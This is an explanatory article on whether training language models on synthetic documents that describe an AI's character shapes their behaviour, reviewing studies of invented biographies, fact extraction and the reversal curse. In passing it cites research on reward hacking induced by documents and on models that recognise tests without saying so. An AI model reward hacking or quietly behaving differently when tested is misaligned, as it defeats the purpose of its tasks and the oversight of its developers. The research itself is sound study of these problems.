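# When descriptions of a model's character in its training data govern its behaviour

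## From a description in the training data to behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and some developers now create part of that text to shape a model's character. For example, they have one model generate thousands of articles, reports and stories in which an AI system is candid about what it does not know, then train another model on them in the hope that it will be candid too. This training directly teaches the model to predict texts about candour. Experiments are needed to show whether it also becomes candid with its users, and the answer may depend on what the texts contain, how many there are, and what training comes before and after them.

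### The stages of training

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training lowers the sum

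L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to token xₜ after the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum marks a sentence as true, or as being about the model itself. A line about how an AI assistant behaves enters it in the same way as a line from a recipe.

Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge and varied body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and intermediate models for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet act as an assistant.

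The next phase, midtraining, has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a workable one: a phase after pretraining and before post-training, shorter than the first and longer than the second, that mixes more specialised data with general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, which its developers chose to improve the model's code, mathematics and question answering. The model still learns by predicting the next token.

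Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Mid-Training*, 2025). In supervised finetuning, the model trains on conversations with marked user and assistant turns. Usually only the assistant's tokens count towards the sum above, so the model learns to produce replies like the assistant's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. This doesn't require a written example of the ideal reply, but someone has to decide what earns a high score.

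Many experimenters save memory when finetuning by using low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer.

### Descriptions, demonstrations and synthetic documents

Suppose a developer wants its assistant, Tern, to admit when it does not know something. The developer could write a demonstration, which is a training example in which the model's own turn shows the behaviour. For example, a user might ask for an obscure date and Tern would say that it does not know. The developer could instead write a description, which is a text that states what a model or character does or values without showing a full example of it answering a user. An article containing the sentence "When Tern does not know the answer, it tells the user so" would be a description. Training on the demonstration gives the model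 practice at producing the reply itself, while training on the description gives it practice at predicting what a writer would put in an article about Tern.

Descriptions and demonstrations are hard to separate in real corpora, because an article can reproduce a whole conversation and a story can narrate one. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, note that the documents they generated about a set of rules included many explicit demonstrations of models following those rules. They therefore built a second corpus that replaced the demonstrations for two of the rules with descriptions of equal length. Without such a comparison, an experimenter cannot tell which kind of text caused the model's behaviour.

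Synthetic document training, which papers usually call synthetic document finetuning (SDF), means training a model on model-written texts that resemble ordinary web documents and carry chosen content. The documents have no user and assistant turns, and the model learns from them as it does in pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) lists news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary, all of which take the chosen fact for granted. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts earlier work by content into facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation (such as how its developer trains and grades it) and claims about how AI systems behave. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) work with facts about the world in *Believe It or Not*. Hu, Wright and colleagues work with claims about AI behaviour in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward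 Hacking*. They further trained pretrained models on documents that discuss reward hacking (scoring well on a task by means that defeat its purpose) but never demonstrate it.

"Synthetic document" refers to the kind of text and "midtraining" to when the model trains on it, so both terms can apply to the same training run. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses "midtraining" for training on documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. Other developers call such an account a constitution.

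### Why developers use documents

Demonstrations are the more direct method, but their first limitation is coverage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Claude Why* that a developer cannot list and train on every situation in which a model might act badly. For example, an assistant trained only on conversations may later be asked to run a company's email account.

The second reason is that demonstrations underspecify what the model should learn from them, as Li and colleagues argue, and this would remain true even if a developer could write unlimited demonstrations. Suppose Tern's developer collects a thousand conversations in which Tern admits that it does not know a historical date. These conversations are consistent with general honesty about ignorance, but also with a special caution about dates or a habit of ending difficult conversations early. A model that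 had learned any of these would do equally well on the training data. A document can resolve the ambiguity by explaining that Tern admits ignorance because people act on its answers and an invented answer can hurt them. A model could in principle work out from that reason what to do when it does not know a drug dose or a train time. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution to explain reasons in this way, and has Claude turn it into several kinds of training data.

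Kutasov and colleagues add that an essay or a story can follow a character's deliberation at length, including the options it rejects, while a conversation alternates between two speakers. They also think documents are a better way to revise what a model absorbed in pretraining, where much of the writing about AI is science fiction in which many of the machines behave badly.

All this is a reason to try training on documents, but it doesn't guarantee that they work. The main danger, which Kutasov and colleagues point out themselves, is that a model may learn to recite a text about its values perfectly and still not act on it.

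### Four levels of success

"The model learned the description" can mean at least four things. Suppose the developer trains a base model on documents about Tern, then gives it ordinary chat training under that name. The chat training includes no example in which Tern doesn't know the answer.

A model has memorised a fact if it can complete the training text. For example, given "When Tern does not know the answer, it", the model continues "tells the user so". A model that never saw the documents is also fairly likely to guess that ending, so the test needs to compare the two models.

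A fact is extractable if the model can give it in answer to a question worded differently from the training text. For example, the training documents say that a character called "Tern" admits when a question is beyond it, and the finished assistant, asked "What do you do when a question is beyond you?", replies that it admits this. That question also asks about "you" rather than Tern. A model could know the fact about Tern but fail to connect it with the assistant whose turn it is writing, so Kutasov and colleagues test questions about what Claude thinks separately from questions about what "you" think.

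A fact is usable if the model applies it in a task that does not ask for it. Suppose a user asks Tern in which year a village chapel got its second bell, and Tern has never come across a record of it. The experimenter describes this case and asks the model to predict the first line of Tern's reply. The question does not mention honesty, so the model has to apply the description unprompted. This skill also has practical value, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately. However, even a correct prediction only describes Tern's behaviour.

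The last level, governing, concerns dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A described disposition is governing if it shapes conduct in new situations, including when another action is tempting. Suppose a user asks the chapel question and the assistant says it does not know. The user replies that the engraver needs the year in ten minutes and that any date will do as long as it sounds right. Inventing one would be easy and would please the user. If the assistant still declines to make up a year, and does the same across many cases that no document described, the description governs. This is a matter of degree, since a disposition might hold against one request and fail at the fifth, or hold in conversation and fail when the assistant is filling in a database by itself. Later training on something else might also wear it away.

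The four levels need not develop in order. A model trained only on demonstrations might reliably admit ignorance but be unable to report that it does so. With descriptions, the usual worry is that the model can report the habit without having it.

A model that admits ignorance under pressure may have learned to do so from ordinary chat training rather than from the documents. To tell which, the experimenter needs a second model whose training differs only in the description. Hu and colleagues wrote two opposed sets of documents, one in which Claude never reward hacks and one in which it often does, with similar frequencies of the related keywords. If models trained on the two sets behave differently, exposure to the vocabulary alone is a poor explanation. The test prompt must also leave out the description. Otherwise the model could take its answer from the prompt, and the result would be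 little evidence of out-of-context reasoning, the use of information learned in training that does not appear in the prompt.

### What can vary in the data

Two experiments can use the same description but differ in many other ways, because building a training corpus involves many choices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of models that recognise a test without saying so, uses a model to list 75 types of document for each fact, such as a blog post or an academic paper. The model then sketches 40 ideas for each type and writes between 1 and 10 documents for each idea. This produces between 3,000 and 30,000 documents per fact, and the new model trains on them once.

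Such a corpus is both large and varied, so when training on it succeeds, we can't tell whether its size or its variety mattered. We need separate names for six conditions.

| Condition | What varies | In Tern's case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exposures | How often the content comes up in training, repeats included | The same notice about Tern, once or a thousand times |
| Paraphrase diversity | How many wordings and sentence orders carry the content | A thousand rewordings of the notice, all still notices |
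| Document diversity | How many kinds of text, settings and angles carry the content | A notice, a court report, a stage comedy, a hostile review |
| Order within a text | Which piece of information comes first | "Tern admits ignorance", or "The assistant that admits ignorance is Tern" |
| Order of training stages | Where the documents stand relative to other training | Documents before the example conversations, or after them |
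| Share of the whole corpus | What fraction of all the training text the documents make up | Half of the text in a stage, or one page in ten thousand |

Exposures and diversity are the two factors that experiments most easily confound. One document seen ten thousand times and ten thousand different documents seen once each give the same number of exposures. Repeated passes over the data also add exposures without adding diversity. Hu and colleagues made three passes over their documents, so the model saw each text three times, word for word.

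Paraphrase diversity and document diversity can also vary independently. A developer can reword one notice many times without changing its genre, or put the same sentence into a memo, a play and an exam paper. Generation pipelines tend to increase both at once. Kutasov and colleagues have Claude propose about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes and write several documents for each, instructing it to make some neutral or critical about the constitution.

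Order within a text matters because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Training on "Tern admits ignorance" trains the model to predict the habit from the name, but not the name from the habit. Rewriting a text with its sentences in a new order therefore changes two of the conditions, order and paraphrase diversity.

Research groups also order the training stages differently. Baines and colleagues train on documents first, then on general instruction-following, and finally on examples of the task they will test. A developer who trains a finished assistant on the same documents is running a different experiment.

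Baines and colleagues mix their documents one to one with ordinary pretraining text and use up to a billion tokens of training at this stage. A billion tokens of documents would be half of a stage mixed that way, 1% of a midtraining stage as long as Olmo 3's, and about 0.017% of Olmo 3's pretraining. Adding ordinary text lowers the documents' share of training without changing how many times the model is trained on them, so a result from a concentrated finetuning run does not automatically carry over to the same documents scattered through pretraining.

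## Invented biographies: facts memorised but not retrievable

A chatbot that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography, but its training data may also have contained the same question with its answer. Filtering can't rule this out, because the web holds questions about Lincoln in too many forms and languages. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on their biographies. They controlled every sentence in which a fact appeared, so they could test whether a memorised fact was also extractable. In their simplest setting, the models could extract almost none of the facts they had memorised.

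### One biography per person

Each invented person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program draws the first five independently at random, using lists of 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The city of work is wherever the employer has its headquarters. The program then writes one sentence per attribute, choosing each from about fifty templates.

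In the basic data set, each person has one biography of six sentences, which always come in the same order. The person's name appears only in the first sentence. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, had mentors at MIT, focused on Communications, had a role at Meta Platforms and worked in Menlo Park.

The main model has 124 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it on the biographies for about 540 passes. They then finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The training data therefore included the biography of everyone in the test, but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

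By the end of pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Finetuning all its weights taught it to answer nearly every question about the people in the finetuning half. On questions about the other half, its best accuracy was 9.7%, averaged over the six attributes. It scored 33% on birth date and an average of about 5% on the other five. Even that 5% is weak evidence of retrieval, since a model that always gave New York as the city of work would answer that question correctly 13.7% of the time.

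A larger model did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, and showed it every biography 1,350 times. They also tried many finetuning settings. Low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen, improved accuracy only slightly, which suggests that overwritten facts were not the main problem. When they had Llama, Meta's language model, write a more natural biography for each person, accuracy was about 10%, so the stiff template prose was not the cause.

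### New wordings and new orders

Allen-Zhu and Li solved the problem by changing the pretraining text. They included more varied biographies of each person and kept the model and the length of training the same.

| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on people without finetuning questions |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
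| Five wordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five entries per person, each with new wording and order | 96.6% |

Extra exposure cannot explain the rise. Training lasted equally long in each case, so with five differently worded entries per person, each person still appeared about 540 times, and each entry only about 108 times. Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%, and replacing "she" or "he" with the full name made facts easier to extract.

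Shuffling the sentences of each biography a single time made retrieval worse. The corpus then contained every possible sentence order, but each person still had only one text, and only about one biography in six began with the birth date. In this comparison, variety across the corpus did not make up for the lack of several versions of each person's biography.

Later work supports the importance of sentence order. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on an adapted version of the biographies and found that random sentence order was crucial and that some variety of wording was also necessary. Instead of finetuning on questions, they measured whether the model could fill in a person's attributes in sentences it had never seen about that person, so their result does not depend on how well finetuning teaches the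 question format.

### Facts stored under the wrong key

Sentence order determines which clues the model has when it predicts a fact. By the time it reaches "Meta Platforms" in Anya's biography, it has read her name and four other facts about her. In the fixed-order data, training therefore always improves the model's estimate of

P(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, major)

whereas a question about her employer supplies only the name, and requires

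P(employer | name).

Nothing in the training objective makes the name a better clue than the facts that follow it. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so date and city together identify almost everyone. A model can predict "Meta Platforms" perfectly by learning that someone born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works there, without connecting the company to the name Anya Forger. When a question then gives only her name, the model lacks the clue it relies on.

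This also explains why birth date is the partial exception. Only the name and a few linking words come before it, so learning to predict it from the biography is very close to learning it from the name. The linking words may be why accuracy is only 33%. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that the birth date could become easier to read from the model's internal state after a phrase such as "was born on", which a question doesn't contain.

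Reordering the sentences removes the shortcut. If Anya's employer comes second in one biography and fifth in another, the model can always use her name to predict it, but cannot always use her birth date and city. The model must also have learned to attach facts to a person's name even when they never came first. With five random orders, a given fact comes first at least once for only about 60% of people (1 − (5/6)⁵), yet accuracy with varied wording reached 96.6%.

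Allen-Zhu and Li checked this account with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an attribute, such as a person's employer, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They froze the pretrained model except for a very small adjustment to its input layer, gave it biographies, and placed probes just before each of the six attributes. They trained the probes on half of the people, so a probe could not succeed on the other half by memorising them.

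If a model can recall the employer from the person's name alone, a probe should find it before any of the six facts has appeared. With one fixed-order biography per person, probe accuracy for the employer stayed around 2%, close to the 1.5% baseline, until the position just before the company's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. With five varied biographies per person, accuracy was almost 100% from the first position. Both models had memorised their biographies but stored the facts differently.

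A further probe used only the person's full name as input. A successful probe shows only that information is present in a simple form, and the model might not use it. But across the data sets, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the finetuned model's answers. When the name alone did not bring up a fact after pretraining, finetuning on questions generally failed to link the fact to the name.

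Partial shuffling solves only part of the problem. In another data set, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the sentences in pairs, with birth date always before birth city, university before major, and employer before city of work, and shuffled only the pairs. The model predicted the birth city much better after reading the birth date, and the same was true of the other pairs. Giving each person five such biographies reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

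The same could happen when documents describe a disposition. Suppose every document about Tern names its developer, then its launch date, and then says that it admits ignorance. The model could link the habit to the developer and the date, which an ordinary user never mentions. Rewording the documents a thousand times would not rule this out if every version kept the same order.

Models that read in both directions also have trouble retrieving memorised facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT, which learns by filling in masked words from the text on both sides. It answered questions about birth dates and majors well but struggled with the other attributes, even with varied biographies. If the masked word is "Bellevue" and "WA" is still visible, the model can use the state as a clue to the city and rely less on the person's name.

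Rewording without reordering presents a puzzle, since it leaves the same facts in front of the employer and still raised accuracy to 41%. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, offer a possible reason. In their simplified model, pretraining stores a fact through the phrase that introduces it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". A question uses a different format, so finetuning has to connect that format to the phrases. When the finetuning set is large enough, they prove that the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

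R · exp(−F K² / 2R²)

where R is the number of interchangeable phrases in the language, K is the number of phrases that pretraining uses for each well-covered fact, and F is the number of facts in the finetuning set. Take 50 phrases and 5,000 finetuning facts. With one phrase per fact the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. With two it is about 0.92, and with three about 0.006. Finetuning can thus unlock facts it never mentions, provided that it reaches enough of the phrases through which pretraining stored them.

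The proof covers a one-layer model that ignores word order, so it cannot explain the benefit of shuffling. But Xu and Chen found the predicted trend in an ordinary GPT-2 that they pretrained on films and their directors. Its answers about films outside the finetuning set improved with more phrasings per fact or more finetuning questions.

### Questions during pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li's other remedy, mixed training, leaves the biographies unchanged but trains the model from the start on everyone's biography together with questions about half of the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6% on the simple data set, which has one fixed-order biography per person, and 77.7% on the Llama-written biographies. When the questions were held back for finetuning, accuracy was around 10% on both data sets.

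Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the order in which the model learned. It quickly learned the answers to the training questions, and then the biographies of the people in those questions. It took longer to learn the other people's biographies, and it learned to answer questions about them last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers and looks up the answers in the textbook. A question puts the name directly before the employer, so the model gets early practice in predicting the employer from the name. It can then use the same kind of link for people it knows only from their biographies.

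However, questions made up an unusually large share of the training tokens, 80%, and smaller shares gave lower accuracy, especially when the biographies had little variety. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that Llama's developers took only 2% of its training tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The experiment supports introducing questions early, but it does not establish that a realistic share of them would have a similar effect.

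Mixing formats can also reduce accuracy on one of them when a model is short of capacity. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained a 35-million-parameter model on 15,000 invented people, a number they chose so that the model could not easily memorise everything. After training on biographies alone, it completed them with the right fact 83.8% of the time. When they added question-answer pairs about the same people, this fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was nearly 100%. In a control where the two formats had no tokens in common, which forced the model to learn them separately, biography accuracy was higher, at 51.5%.

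The two experiments are compatible. Howe and Wingate measured how well the model completes biographies, and tested it on questions about people whose questions it had trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed models had to answer questions about people whose questions they had not trained on, and they still predicted the facts in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. But a developer who adds a second format to a small model's training data cannot assume that the two formats will reinforce each other.

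### What celebrities do for everyone else

Rewriting every fact in a large corpus would be expensive, so it matters whether varied texts about some people help the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the pretraining data and gave each of them five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. These "celebrities" stand for people who are written about a lot online. The original 100,000 still had one biography each, with the sentences in random order, and the finetuning questions were only about celebrities.

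Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with Llama-written biographies. The texts about these people had not changed, but the probes could now often find their facts near their names. Variety in the texts about some people can therefore teach the model a way of storing facts that it also applies to someone it has read about in only one text.

The extra text has to be similar to the biographies, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with books and Wikipedia articles, the model's English improved but it still struggled to extract facts from the biographies. Celebr-ity biographies also helped less when their sentences were shuffled and everyone else's stayed in a fixed order, or when only one group's biographies repeated the person's full name.

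Zucchet and colleagues partly explain the celebrity effect. Their models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, then reached a plateau where they made almost no progress on facts about individuals. During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts a fact about them. When the researchers restarted training from scratch but supplied the attention patterns of a fully trained model, the plateau disappeared. Making some people more frequent than others in the training data also shortened it. A few well-covered people can apparently help the model develop these attention patterns sooner, and the model can then use them to recall facts about everyone.

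This is also a reason to doubt that the failure in small models carries over directly to large ones. Pretraining on the web exposes a model to varied texts about millions of people, so it may already have a suitable way of storing facts when it is trained on a new name.

### Larger models and real documents

The basic failure occurs in more than one network. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained similar results with a small Llama architecture, and in follow-up work with a billion-parameter model and biographies of 20 million people. They also report that another research group confirmed their findings on a pretrained Llama with 7 billion parameters.

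Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where pretrained models do use facts they learned by rote. They taught eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless token that stood for a relation such as "mother", and the answer. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times on 100 facts for each of five relations, then finetuned it for a single pass on half of the facts, using one natural wording per relation. It then answered correctly 76% of the time on facts outside the finetuning set, up from 36% before finetuning.

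For facts about authors, more repetition even raised accuracy on new question wordings, from 35% when the model had gone through the bare facts three times before finetuning to 98% when it had gone through them ten times. Verbatim repetition is therefore not an obstacle in itself. But these experiments differ from Allen-Zhu and Li's in two ways at once. The models had already been pretrained, and only one token stood between the name and the answer, so no birth date or university was available as a rival clue. The result fits the explanation in terms of P(employer | name), but it doesn't show that a pretrained model could retrieve the same fact from the end of a long, fixed biography.

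The invented facts are a more serious limitation. Anya's employer is random, so nothing else the model has learned could help it remember or infer that she works at Meta. A description of a character is usually much less arbitrary. If a document explains that Tern admits ignorance because people act on its answers, the model can connect this to a lot it has already learned about honesty and advice. That may make the description easier to extract than a random employer, so the percentages from the biographies can't be assumed to apply to descriptions of character.

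Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, also criticise earlier studies for using only biographical facts, and they tested more complex material. They took 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the training data for OLMo 2, an open model family, ended. They continued pretraining on the original documents, the originals with nine paraphrases, or versions that included a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions and answers on the same content. Every model saw the same number of tokens about the documents.

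In the setting closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model gave these results on multiple-choice questions:

| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from the document |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and other kinds of text | 40.3% | 49.2% |
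| Other kinds of text only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing here, and Lee and colleagues found that they help only when the model trains on smaller batches of text. Other kinds of text did help, which suggests that varying the type of document matters, rather than varying the wording. The gains on stated facts were only a few points, much smaller than those in the biography experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model benefited little from the other kinds of text, but the benefit grew with model size, so a study of only small models could easily have missed it.

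Of the four trained models, the one that never saw the originals did best on the multiple-choice questions but worst at completing statements close to the original wording. Again, better memory of a document's sentences did not mean better use of its content, this time with real documents and a much larger model.

The gap between memorised and extractable facts is smaller in leading commercial models, but it still exists. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Some of those failures were on questions that reverse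 the order in which Wikipedia mentions the two things a fact connects.

Facts from little-read pages were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. This resembles the contrast between people with one biography and people with five, but popular subjects have both more texts and more varied ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of exposure and diversity. The wording of the question made no significant difference, but this does not show whether the number of wordings in the training data matters.

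When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already learned. A model that has learned only P(employer | name and the preceding facts) could in principle benefit in the same way, by writing out Anya's birth date, city, university and major before naming her employer.

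## Reversed questions and the order of training stages

So far, every question about Anya Forger has included her name, and the answer has been a fact about her. A reversed question instead includes her birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the answer is her name. A model trained only on biographies that begin with the person's name will almost always fail to answer it, even if it answers the ordinary questions about her correctly.

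### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a unique description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and finetuned GPT-3 models on short documents about them. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

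The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new wordings:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name, but the zeros are not. Given a description, the models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data, so there was no sign of partial learning either. This held for every size of GPT-3 tested, and a Llama model and models trained on a larger data set also failed the reversed questions. Paraphrases, which helped so much with the biographies, did not help here because they all kept the same order.

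Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it named the child for only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

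### Why the reverse probability need not rise

For the text "A is B", the training loss is

L = − log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

The last term rewards the model for predicting B after A, but no term rewards it for predicting A after B. Although "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact, they are different strings, and a model can consistently give one a high probability and the other a low one.

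A very small model makes this exact. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, analyse a one-layer model that amounts to a table of scores when the text has just two tokens. The entry Y(t, c) is the score that the preceding token c gives to the next token t, and

p(t | c) = exp Y(t, c) / Σᵤ exp Y(u, c)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. All scores start at zero. Training on "A B" changes only the scores that A gives, and p(B | A) approaches 1. The scores that B gives never change, so p(A | B) stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is a random guess. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had earlier traced the failure to the same asymmetry in the weights.

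The proof does not cover large models, because they share weights between tokens. An update on "A is B" could in principle also add information about A to the model's representation of B. But as Berglund and colleagues point out, the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether it will later have to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether that missing target is the cause. They finetuned Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on examples that each showed a sentence with some words masked, followed by the full sentence. When the name was masked, the model had to predict it from the description. Accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities reached 45.0%, compared with almost zero after ordinary training. When they masked other words but never the name, accuracy was 0%.

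The successful models still did not seem to store a single fact that they could use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse lay far apart in the model's activations, and a linear probe could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stored the two separately, although the probe could have missed a more complicated link between them.

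The most direct remedy is therefore to train on facts in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly identical forward and reverse accuracy after such training, and attributes reversal failures to order rather than to difficulty with inverse relations. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text a second time with its words in reverse order, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. But left-to-right models may not need every fact in reverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the finetuning data of a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

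### Newer models

Newer models still fail on reversed questions if their training contains only one order. Jeon and colleagues finetuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent model built for reasoning, on statements that lead from a parent to a child. It correctly answered 99.0% of questions in that direction and 3.0% in reverse. When they trained it from child to parent instead, the figures were 100% and 1.0%.

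LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, did much better. Such models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so training on "A is B" can include predicting A from B. LLaDA scored 76.7% from parent to child and 48.3% in reverse, still a considerable gap.

The gap is smaller in leading commercial models. When Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 without reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts if the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% if the question reversed that order. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models, so they could recognise answers that they could not produce.

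The two sets of results are consistent if the web states many facts in both orders, whereas the finetuning data used only one. Golovneva and colleagues argue that many facts are too rare to appear in both orders, even in trillions of tokens. A developer's invented documents about a new assistant are closer to the finetuning case, since no other text will state their facts in the missing order.

### Facts that a model has to write down first

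Reversal is one of four tasks that Allen-Zhu and Li set in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. They returned to the invented biographies and mostly used a model trained on five varied versions of each, so it could recall birth dates and majors almost perfectly. They then tested whether it could do anything else with these facts.

The first task, retrieval, was usually easy, but not when a question asked for only the end of a memorised sequence. A model could give Anya's full birth date, October 2, 1996, yet struggle to give the year alone, because it had learned to produce the year after the month and day. When the biographies always named the employer before the city of work, a model could give the two in that order but did much worse when asked for the city first.

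Classification means applying a simple rule to one fact about a person, for example to decide whether Anya was born in an even month. Comparison means applying a rule to facts about two people. Allen-Zhu and Li assigned each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked whose major was luckier, or by how much. They finetuned the model on questions about up to 50,000 people and tested it on the other 50,000. They trained one version to answer immediately. For another, half of the training answers stated the relevant fact, for example "October", before giving the result.

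| Task, after finetuning on 50,000 people | Baseline | Trained and tested without the written fact | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained and tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckiness of major, modulo 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
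| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The 95.3% accuracy for even months is weak evidence of success, because the model only had to sort twelve months into two groups, and accuracy was only 75.9% with 10,000 people in the training data. For majors, accuracy stayed close to the baseline when the model did not write out the fact. In a larger experiment, even 2.5 million training examples barely helped the model rank majors. Practice with writing out facts also did not teach the model to do the step without writing them.

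Once the model has written "October", it no longer has to recall the month and only has to classify a word in the text. The model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it guessed correctly in half of the remaining cases, we would expect an accuracy of about 95.5%. The measured accuracy was 94.2%.

This affects whether a model can use a fact. A model may be able to report that Tern admits ignorance but fail to apply this in a task unless it first writes the fact out. The difficulty concerns facts recalled from training, since models can do some reasoning steps without writing them out when the information is in the prompt.

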